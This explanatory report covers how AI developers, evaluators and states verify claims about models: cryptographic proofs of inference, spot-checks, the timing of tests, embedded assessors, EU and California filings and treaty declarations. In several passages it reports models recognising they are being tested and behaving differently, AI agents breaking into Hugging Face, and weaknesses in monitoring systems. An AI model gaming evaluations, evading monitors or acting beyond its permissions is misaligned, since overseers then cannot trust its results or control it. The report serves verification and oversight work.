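A zero-knowledge proof protects A's secrets but not B's, because B has to give A the questions so that A's computers can run the model on them. This is a serious weakness if the questions are hazardous.

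### Checking a large calculation with little work

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose A claims that an input matrix X times a weight matrix W gives Y, where X has a rows and n columns and W has n rows and b columns. Repeating the multiplication would take a × n × b steps. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, uses a known shortcut that treats the entries of Y as the coefficients of a polynomial in z. If A's claim is right, then for every value of z

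Σᵢ Σⱼ z^(ib+j) Yᵢⱼ = Σₖ (Σᵢ z^(ib) Xᵢₖ) × (Σⱼ z^j Wₖⱼ)

If any entry of Y is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials and can agree at no more than ab − 1 values of z. When Y has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, that is about 17 million values. If z is chosen at random from 2¹²⁴ possibilities, A's chance of passing the check with a wrong entry is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A has to commit to X, W and Y before learning z, since otherwise it could choose a wrong Y that passes the check at that z.

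When n is also 4,096, the shortcut reduces the work to be proved by a factor of about 2,000. B never sees W, because the proof system applies the test to committed values and shows only that the two sides match. For steps other than multiplication, many systems prove that each step matches a row in a public table of inputs and outputs.

If B chooses z, the proof convinces only B, because an outsider cannot rule out that A and B agreed on z beforehand. Most systems therefore calculate z by hashing everything A has committed to so far. A cannot predict the hash before committing, and anyone can check the proof without contacting A. Any number of intermediaries can pass the proof along without signing it.

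### From the test to later answers

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of the method for whole evaluations. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that the prover can send in a single message. South and colleagues proved the outputs of a model with private weights on a public dataset, then combined the proofs into an attestation that the model had reached a stated level of performance or fairness. The models were small by today's standards.

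Luck and colleagues describe how a certificate can cover a model's later use as well:

1. A publishes c, the commitment to its model.
2. A proves to B that the model inside c scores below 20 on T.
3. B checks the proof and signs a certificate for c.
4. When a customer sends a question x, A returns the answer y with a proof that the model inside c gives y for x.

The customer checks the last proof against the same c that B certified. This links the tested model to the deployed one without special hardware. A might not have to prove every answer. After receiving the answers, customers could pick a few at random for A to prove, and A could not prove an answer from another model unless the certified model would have given the same answer.

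### What a proof costs

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2022 estimate that cryptographic proofs typically take at least 1,000 times as much work as the calculation itself. In 2024 the zkLLM system needed about 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. By late 2025 Wang was designing proofs for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

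In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves which model produced a reply. Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (Infobae, 2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. At its reported speed, FlashProve would need about nine seconds. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), from the same month, describes a system for models of around 30 billion parameters.

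The FlashProve figures in the table come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The zkLLM times come from Anchuri and colleagues, who ran zkLLM on an older consumer GPU.

| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Time to prove | 388 seconds for one run | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
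| Proof size | 0.18 MB | 18.8 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check | 2.4 seconds | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Cost compared with running the model | Not given | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Hides the weights? | Yes | Yes | No |

This overhead looks acceptable for a test, which A runs once, even if it is too high for ordinary customer service. Suppose B's test has 10,000 multiple-choice questions, each within FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens. At the reported speed, A would need about 26 hours on one H100 GPU to generate the proofs. B would receive 188 GB of proofs and could check them in about two and a half hours on a 24-thread processor, with each thread checking a separate proof.

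FlashProve suits this kind of test unusually well because it checks a single token by default and the answer is a single letter. Many current tests would exceed that limit because they let a model reason at length or use tools before it answers. Solberg proved sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, which took 398 seconds. That length might cover one long chain of reasoning, but probably not an agent that works for hours.

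Giving up the zero-knowledge property can also expose a model's weights. Sable's proofs reveal some intermediate values from the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would expose the weights, so the system is meant for open models. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture. Infobae adds that the time it takes to produce a proof might leak something about the weights, a risk that Anthropic left out of this version.

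B also has to trust the software that checks the proof. Anthropic used the proof assistant Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, and wrote a slow checker in Lean as a reference. Help Net Security reports that the company does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system. The fast checker gave the same result as the Lean one on every test proof.

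FlashProve and Sable build their commitments from hash functions, so their proofs should remain secure against a powerful quantum computer. zkLLM's proofs are much shorter, but they rely on mathematics that such a computer would break. A buyer who needs proofs that will still convince people in 2040 should probably accept the larger files.

### The model in the proof may not be the model in use

AI models normally calculate with floating-point numbers, which the hardware rounds, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. A proof needs exactly one right answer, so FlashProve and Sable work on a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. This version sometimes behaves differently from the original.

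Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of the 192 ordinary replies Anthropic's researchers examined matched the first choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. Solberg found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The effect on scores can be much smaller, with a difference of at most 1.6 percentage points on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, for two newer Qwen models.

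Even 1.6 points could matter near the limit. As with an audit of a compressed copy, the developer can solve this by serving the version that B certified. This seems feasible, though the developer would have to accept a slightly worse product. Solberg's serving software ran the whole-number model as fast as an ordinary 8-bit version for one user at a time, and at 79% of the 8-bit version's speed for 32 users at once.

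### Opening a few random entries

Anchuri and colleagues avoid proving the whole calculation. The prover commits to all the intermediate values, and the recipient checks a small random selection. In the terms of the running example:

1. A publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. A runs the model, commits to every intermediate value, and sends B the output along with this second commitment.
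3. B sends a random number. It selects one value in the output layer, then one of the values that fed into it from the layer before, and so on back to the input.
4. A opens the selected values, everything that fed directly into them, and the weights that connect them.
5. B recalculates each selected value and compares it with the one A committed to.

For each selected value aⱼ, B checks that

aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

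where the aᵢ are the values that fed into it, the wᵢⱼ are the weights and φ is a fixed function. B follows a path because scattered checks worked badly. Similar models differ mainly in their later layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass. A path always runs from the output that A claims to the input that B supplied.

On Llama-2-7B, committing to the intermediate values took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM on the same machine. B's check took 12 milliseconds, and the proof was about 3.4 MB.

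In return, B gets only approximate assurance. The method works best against a provider that secretly runs a different model. In experiments, it distinguished the chat version of Llama-2-7B from the base version it was derived from, although their weights are very similar. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge intermediate values for the chat model, and none of about 3.5 million path checks came close to passing. They note that better attacks may exist, and they leave open whether the method is secure against arbitrary cheating by a provider running a language model.

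A careful cheat would change as little as possible. If A alters one value in a layer of 4,096, a random path finds it with a probability of 1 in 4,096. Suppose that one altered value is enough to spoil an answer, and that A needs to bring its score down from 23 to 17 on a test of 10,000 questions. A has to spoil 600 answers. If B checks one path per question, the chance of catching A is

1 − (4095/4096)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 14%

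B can check more paths, but the proofs grow accordingly. Anchuri and colleagues recommend the method where there are many queries or heavy penalties for cheating, so it suits a company selling millions of answers better than two rivals who need to settle one result. The method is also not zero-knowledge, so each check shows B some of A's real weights.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026), an independent researcher, tries to combine random checks with secrecy. The scheme, which is separate from Anthropic's, leaves the floating-point model running as usual and checks random blocks of the calculation against allowed rounding errors, inside a proof that hides the weights. At the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the calculation or half of the generated tokens wrong and still pass. Lowering this tolerance to 10% means a proof takes about 6.6 times as much work.

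Those settings are meant to catch a provider that runs a cheaper model, but they give B little protection in a test. If a model reasons for 500 tokens and then picks an answer, changing the answer alters about 0.2% of the tokens, well within even the stricter tolerance. Song excludes such small changes from the scheme's guarantees. A test result therefore still seems to need a full proof or an enclave.

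### When the prover knows the test first

A sound proof can still mislead B about how the model will behave. Luck and colleagues showed that a dishonest provider could certify a model as over 99% accurate on the auditor's data even though it scored under 30% on fresh data from the same distribution. The proof is valid because the model does reach the certified accuracy on the auditor's data.

The trouble comes from the order of events. The provider sees the test before committing to a model, so it can choose a model that suits those particular questions. What A proves and what B wants to know are different:

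- **Proved:** score(M, T) < 20 for this one test T.
- **Wanted:** the average score of M on fresh tests from the same source is below 20.

The first statement is good evidence for the second if A chose M independently of T, but it may be no evidence at all if A knew T beforehand. The commitment doesn't help, because it only stops A from changing M afterward, and A could already have chosen M to do well on T.

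In some of the experiments, the provider could cheat knowing only part of the test. Statistical comparisons between the provider's training data and the auditor's data did not reveal the cheating. The main experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, on six public datasets about subjects such as income and credit. The evidence for neural networks is preliminary, so the 30% figure is a poor guide to how far a language model's score could fall, although the logical gap is the same for any model.

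Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. For three of the six, the vulnerability depends on how someone uses the scheme, because the papers suggest using public datasets but do not specify when the prover sees the data. South and colleagues also used public data, so their method has the same weakness whenever the developer knows the benchmark before it commits.

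### Committing first, and what fresh questions cost

Reversing the order fixes this. A first commits to its model, then B draws a fresh random test and sends it to A, and A proves the model's score. Luck and colleagues prove that this closes the gap, up to a margin of error that depends on the number of questions.

Let n be the number of questions and δ the margin, written as a fraction. B accepts if the measured score is no more than δ above the limit. The chance of wrongly rejecting a model whose true score is within the limit is at most

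2e^(−2nδ²)

and so is the chance of accepting a model whose true score is more than 2δ above it. Luck and colleagues give two settings that keep both chances below 0.1%. For a limit of 20, they work out as follows.

| Questions | Margin δ | B accepts a measured score up to | The true score is then at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 22 | 24 |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 21 | 22 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. If B cannot tolerate a true score above 20, it has to set a stricter pass mark, such as 18 in the first row.

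A's measured score of 17 is three points below the limit. By the same formula, B would need about 4,200 fresh questions to be 99.9% sure that the margin is not luck. The formula is cautious because it holds for any score, and the usual approximation for scores near 20% gives about 1,700. Either number is large when experts in biological weapons must write the questions.

B can also use each set of questions only once, because A's next model may have trained on it, as may a rival developer's model if A shares the questions. If A submits 27 unacceptable models, each with a 0.1% chance of passing its own fresh set, the chance that at least one passes is only about 2.7%, but B has used up 27 sets. B might reasonably charge for each attempt or limit the number of attempts.

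*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies how much an untrusted model owner, here A, can help with B's work. In the simplest version, A grades all the answers and B regrades a random few. If B needs to detect a difference of g, it has to grade a number of answers proportional to 1/g instead of 1/g². For a difference of two percentage points, that means 50 answers instead of 2,500, up to constant factors.

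This would save a lot of money where experts have to read each answer. The method works even when A and B grade somewhat differently, provided that g is more than twice their average disagreement. But it does not reduce the number of fresh questions. Couteau and colleagues prove that B still needs a number of questions proportional to 1/g², no matter how many messages A and B exchange, unless the true score is close to 0 or 100.

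They found one exception, which is that B can manage with far fewer calls to the generator as well if a program generates the questions from random numbers. A and B could both run the program on a public random value, such as a lottery result, that neither could predict when A committed. The test would then measure how the model does on generated questions, which may not be what B cares about.

Luck and colleagues mention two other ways to save questions. The parties could use multi-party computation to hide the questions from A during the test, although an enclave would do this with much less overhead. Or B could keep testing the model on real users' requests after release, which supplies fresh data for as long as people use the model. Users would have to agree, and a dangerous model would already be in use before B found the problem.

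The guarantee also assumes that the questions are independent samples from a clearly defined source. If B's experts write new questions that closely resemble old ones A has seen, A could prepare for the style and subject without knowing the new questions, and the formula would overstate B's assurance.

### Models that recognise a test

Even with fresh questions, A's model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. If it answers badly in a test and well in use, A can produce valid proofs for both sets of answers against the same commitment. A may not have intended this, since a model could learn to do it in training. Because the proof hides the weights, B cannot inspect them for the cause.

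Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, suggest that this is a practical problem. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes an account by the outside evaluator Apollo Research, which found no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests. However, the model's output often included remarks that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment. A zero-knowledge proof of Apollo's results would not have made them more informative.

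A model's remark about testing does not show that recognising the test changed its behaviour, but there is some evidence that the two are linked. According to the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test made that model misbehave more often in some settings. Evaluators need access to a model's internals to run such experiments, and a proof designed to hide the weights does not give them that access.

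B could make its test harder to recognise by mixing its questions with real users' requests, or by using only real requests. Using only real requests works poorly for testing dangerous abilities because the relevant requests are rare. If one request in 100,000 asks for help with a biological weapon, a sample of 40,000 will probably contain none. B would then have to write those requests itself, and the model might recognise them as a test.

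## Assessors and regulators as intermediaries

In the arrangement most widely used today, an intermediary, C, sees A's secrets, forms a judgement and tells B the conclusion. A few people therefore have access to the secrets, whereas a zero-knowledge proof hides A's weights from everyone. B relies on contracts, laws and C's reputation instead of the encryption used in the technical schemes.

The intermediary, C, may be an assessor A has invited or a regulator A must report to. Assessors can see a great deal, but only while A allows it. Regulators can punish A, but much of what they see is what A has chosen to write down.

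### The promises of September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

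Later that month President Trump presented a voluntary agreement with AI companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the accord as encouraging companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could satisfy that wording by hiring a firm for a week, showing it one model and keeping the report private. CNBC notes that nobody had settled who would fund the evaluators, what they would see or whom they would report to. B therefore learns little from A's signing of the accord and has to look at A's contract with its evaluator.

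### Two sets of terms

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun working inside the company. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo specialises in studying deceptive behaviour by models, Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire researches how models work internally.

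The table compares three of the agreements. METR's terms come from Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, and Transluce's come from its own *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* report Apollo's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
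|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed claims about whether models work against their developers | OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons | Any extra access that OpenAI declines |
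| What the company may remove from a report | Narrowly defined material | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| How a reader learns of it | METR can question redactions in public | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce lists the access it requested and was refused, and can disclose restrictions that affected its conclusions |

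The largest difference is who chooses the scope. METR's staff at Anthropic have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, so they can follow a question from one system to another. At OpenAI, each engagement starts from an agreed list. METR's work there covers misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest yet to use reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. The two have provisionally agreed on a further study of OpenAI's monitoring.

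Goodfire's engagement is closer to technical help. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings. thezvi thinks it looks like contract work and points out that none of the four engagements checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, and Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can approve team members in many cases and choose which staff they meet. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

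Anthropic's terms are also less generous to evaluators other than METR. Reuters describes three tiers. An evaluator in the lowest tier investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An evaluator in the middle tier gets more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can challenge publicly. METR is in the top tier, while SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest. If A tells B that an independent evaluator has reviewed its model, B should ask which tier the evaluator was in.

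These terms followed difficult negotiations. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic disputed that this account described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. An evaluator with a weaker reputation than METR's would probably have secured less favorable terms.

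### Money, conversations and delay

METR takes no payment for its assessments and relies on donations, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. Refusing fees removes one obvious pressure, but both organisations still depend on companies for access, without which they could not do this work. Refusing fees also makes the work hard to expand. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model.

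Apollo's terms contain an unusual rule about information shared in conversation. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

The rule has some merit, because engineers can be mistaken and a formal attestation puts the company on record in a way that an informal remark does not. But the rule also gives the prover control over some of the most useful evidence against itself. A reader who learns that OpenAI declined to attest to something will not know whether the problem was a trivial error or a serious failure.

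Apollo may speak only with staff whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that interviews help researchers find their blind spots, and complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

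Staff may hesitate to talk to outside evaluators even when the rules allow it. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that account. Whoever is right, an employee deciding whether to mention a problem to Apollo will know about the dismissals.

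OpenAI's protocols also provide for "responsible disclosure periods". In computer security, the term means keeping a flaw secret until someone has fixed it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before publication. A delay makes sense for a flaw that outsiders could exploit, but less sense for a finding about the model's own tendencies, since B may have to decide whether to rely on the model before the report appears.

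The ban on publishing results about internal-only models seems to remove the results B would most want. A developer's most capable model may be one it has not released, and Transluce will examine at least one unreleased model. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them, but the public will read only about released models.

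### Reading a redacted report

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). These terms were looser than those for the embedded team's work, which was a separate project. For the assessment, METR studied about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the change.

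Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removal, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what they covered.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is plausible, but B cannot test it, because the same redactions would also hide evidence that was merely embarrassing.

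B can still learn something from how METR words its statements about redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no company removed anything important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes every redaction that mattered. The October assessment discloses that most of the best evidence is missing. These reports deserve different amounts of trust, and B can tell which deserve more only because METR was free to describe the redactions.

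An assessor who has seen the original can also judge whether the redactions were reasonable. METR (2026) did this in its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6. Its criteria included the scope of the redactions and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them.

A padded hash could add a little protection with very little effort. If METR published a padded hash of its full report on the day it released the redacted one, a court or regulator that later obtained the full version could confirm that nobody had rewritten it since.

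### Confidential filings in the EU and California

Regulators receive some evidence that the public never sees. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale harm to public safety. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send a report on each of these models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

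California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to send summaries of certain risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

| | EU model report | California internal-use summary |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Companies that signed the code's safety chapter | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
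| Content | The model, its risks, the test results, the safeguards and the case for release | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models |
| Deadline | By the time the model goes on the EU market | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Public access | The Commission can refuse requests to protect commercial interests, unless a public interest outweighs them | Exempt from the state's public records law |
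| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

If the EU's AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report by the deadline and the full report up to 15 working days later. It must then update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The company may not redact the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires it to. For each relevant evaluation, the report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random samples make it harder for the company to show only good behaviour, but the AI Office has to trust that the company chose them at random. The company could solve this by first sending a hash of all its transcripts as a commitment, after which the AI Office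 would supply the random number that selects the samples.

The code also calls for outside evaluators in most cases. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) points out that the code asks for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. The paper adds that outside evaluators often get limited access and little time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous.

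Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials who handle the filings to protect trade secrets and source code, request only data that they strictly need, and delete the data once they no longer need them. Deletion protects A, but it may leave a later official with nothing to compare when a question arises about an old report.

The Commission can check a company's report for itself. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for these models, so it can demand documents, request source code, and test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can also fine a company for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but the Act lists this offence alongside the duty to answer formal requests. To punish a false statement in a report sent under the voluntary code, the Commission might therefore first have to make such a request, or show that the company had broken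 one of the Act's underlying duties.

California's filing covers a company's internal use of a powerful model before release, which the EU report can miss. That use may last for months, and a report due at release would come too late to warn anyone about it. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including a model evading its developer's control.

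The office receives only a summary, though, and SB 53 gives it no power to test the model or inspect the evidence. It must restrict access to the summary to staff with a specific need to know. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time is not a violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.01% of that revenue, compared with 3% in the EU. Such a company may worry more about the lawsuit than the fine.

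Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a published document must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law requires part of what METR had to negotiate, except that the developer writes the explanation itself.

### What people can do that a proof cannot

A proof can establish only the claim its designers chose, but a human assessor can notice that they chose the wrong one. Alongside its October assessment, METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. It also concluded that the public version understated how much development had accelerated. An enclave could have confirmed every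 number in the public version without revealing that the overall impression was misleading.

Human assessors can also look for weaknesses that nobody has listed. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Assessors can also decline to reach a conclusion, as Apollo did when Claude Opus 4.6 kept remarking that it was probably in a test. A program that must print a score between 0 and 100 cannot decline unless someone planned for it.

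This flexibility matters most while the science is unsettled. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety, because companies rarely make standard claims that can be clearly confirmed or refuted, and researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Apollo's four claims about OpenAI's models are a partial exception. For example, evidence could refute the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

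Cotra does not conclude that everyone should simply trust the assessors. If the methods are immature, an assessor's private judgement may be wrong too, and other researchers can find the mistake only if they see the evidence. This is a strong objection to heavy redaction, but it is weaker for facts that would help someone build a weapon or steal a model, because publishing them could cause the harm the assessment was meant to prevent.

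An AI company also produces more records than a small team can read. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI for six days in total. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. B may not realise that the expert it relies on has read only a small part of the evidence.

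### Capture, leaks and revocable access

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the independence rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw. METR also has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

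The last point seems the most serious, because it undermines Amodei's comparison with banking. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor after a critical report, but Anthropic can still end its arrangement with METR, even though it has given up its veto over METR's findings. METR's staff know this when they decide how to phrase a conclusion. Social ties are harder to weigh. Few people understand these models well, and most of them have worked or lived near the companies that build them.

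METR's criticism of Anthropic's public risk report is some evidence against capture, but it is weaker than it looks. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the report came out, and investors may not see "development is twice as fast as last year" as bad news. A finding that made the company cancel a product launch would be a better test.

The companies mainly fear that assessors will pass secrets to competitors. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having employees watch the assessors at work and barring assessors embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures would reduce leaks but somewhat weaken the assessment, because an engineer is less likely to speak frankly in front of a colleague, and an assessor who sees only one company has nothing to compare it with. Details of a company's security can be as sensitive as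 its training methods, since anyone who stole METR's notes on monitoring vulnerabilities could use them to get around the monitoring system.

A government office can assess a company without an invitation, but only if the law gives it access. Even then, regulators compete with AI companies for the same few experts, and officials may later want jobs at the companies they supervise. A government that hopes its national industry will lead the world may also prefer not to find anything wrong.

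### A certificate that others cannot check

Suppose C is honest and competent and certifies that A's model is safe. B cannot repeat C's reasoning, and C cannot show B the evidence without breaking its promise to A. Each new reader of the certificate, unlike someone who holds a zero-knowledge proof, has to decide how far to trust C, as outsiders depended on AVERI's judgement in the Gemini test.

A customer in C's own country has some reason to trust C, because the customer can complain to a court, a newspaper or a member of parliament if C turns out to have lied. A rival state has no such recourse, and may suspect that C's government told C what to sign.

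Let q be the chance, as B sees it, that C signs whatever its government wants. Otherwise C is honest and certifies 95% of safe models and 5% of dangerous ones. If B thought beforehand that A's model was equally likely to be safe or dangerous, then after seeing the certificate B should put the chance that it is dangerous at

(0.05 + 0.95q) / (1 + q)

A customer who is sure that C is honest sets q at 0 and gets 5%. A rival that sets q at one half gets 35%. If the rival is certain that C does as it is told, the chance stays at 50%, so the certificate gives it no information. The numbers are only illustrative, but even slight suspicion matters. With q at 0.1, the chance is about 13%, more than twice the customer's figure.

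A refusal, by contrast, means a 95% chance of danger whatever q is, because in this example a captured C always signs and only an honest C ever refuses. A regulator that has visibly refused certificates to its own country's leading companies therefore gives foreigners a reason to lower q. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, citing 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face incident, that the state said showed a loss of control. The lawsuit might persuade a foreign government that California can act against its own companies, but it would be weaker evidence about federal agencies, which are the likely signers of a statement meant for Beijing.

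The confidentiality rules make the rival's problem worse. The EU code allows a company to make redactions that national security law requires, and SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect US national security. A rival would expect companies to use these exceptions to remove the most important facts about military use. The AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators in other countries, but only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality, and rival states are the least likely to have one.

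A regulator outside the developer's own country might be more convincing. American developers that sell in Europe and have signed the EU's code of practice already report to the EU's AI Office, which has less reason than an American agency to protect them. China might still regard the EU as too close to the United States, and the AI Office would see only what American law allowed the companies to send. A rival that accepts no outside regulator would want its own inspectors, or evidence it can check without trusting anyone on the other side.

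## Sealed declarations of computing hardware between states

Inspectors need a list of sites before they can visit any. Suppose A and B are now rival states that want to limit how much computing power goes into training AI models. B wants to know where A's large data centres are and how many AI chips each one holds. A does not want to hand over that list at the start of talks, because B would keep it if the talks failed, and some of the sites may serve A's military or intelligence agencies.

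Nuclear negotiators have faced the same problem. The United States asked North Korea for a full declaration of its weapons sites, which North Korea could reasonably regard as a list of targets. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that the state commit to its whole list on the first day and reveal the entries one at a time as the talks progress. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) had already explored the idea for warhead inventories.

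### Forty sites and one root

Suppose A has 40 large data centres. A writes an entry for each in two layers, so that it can reveal where a site is before it reveals what the site contains:

inner = H(r′ ‖ chip types, numbers and serial numbers)

leaf = H(r ‖ n ‖ location, operator and status ‖ inner)

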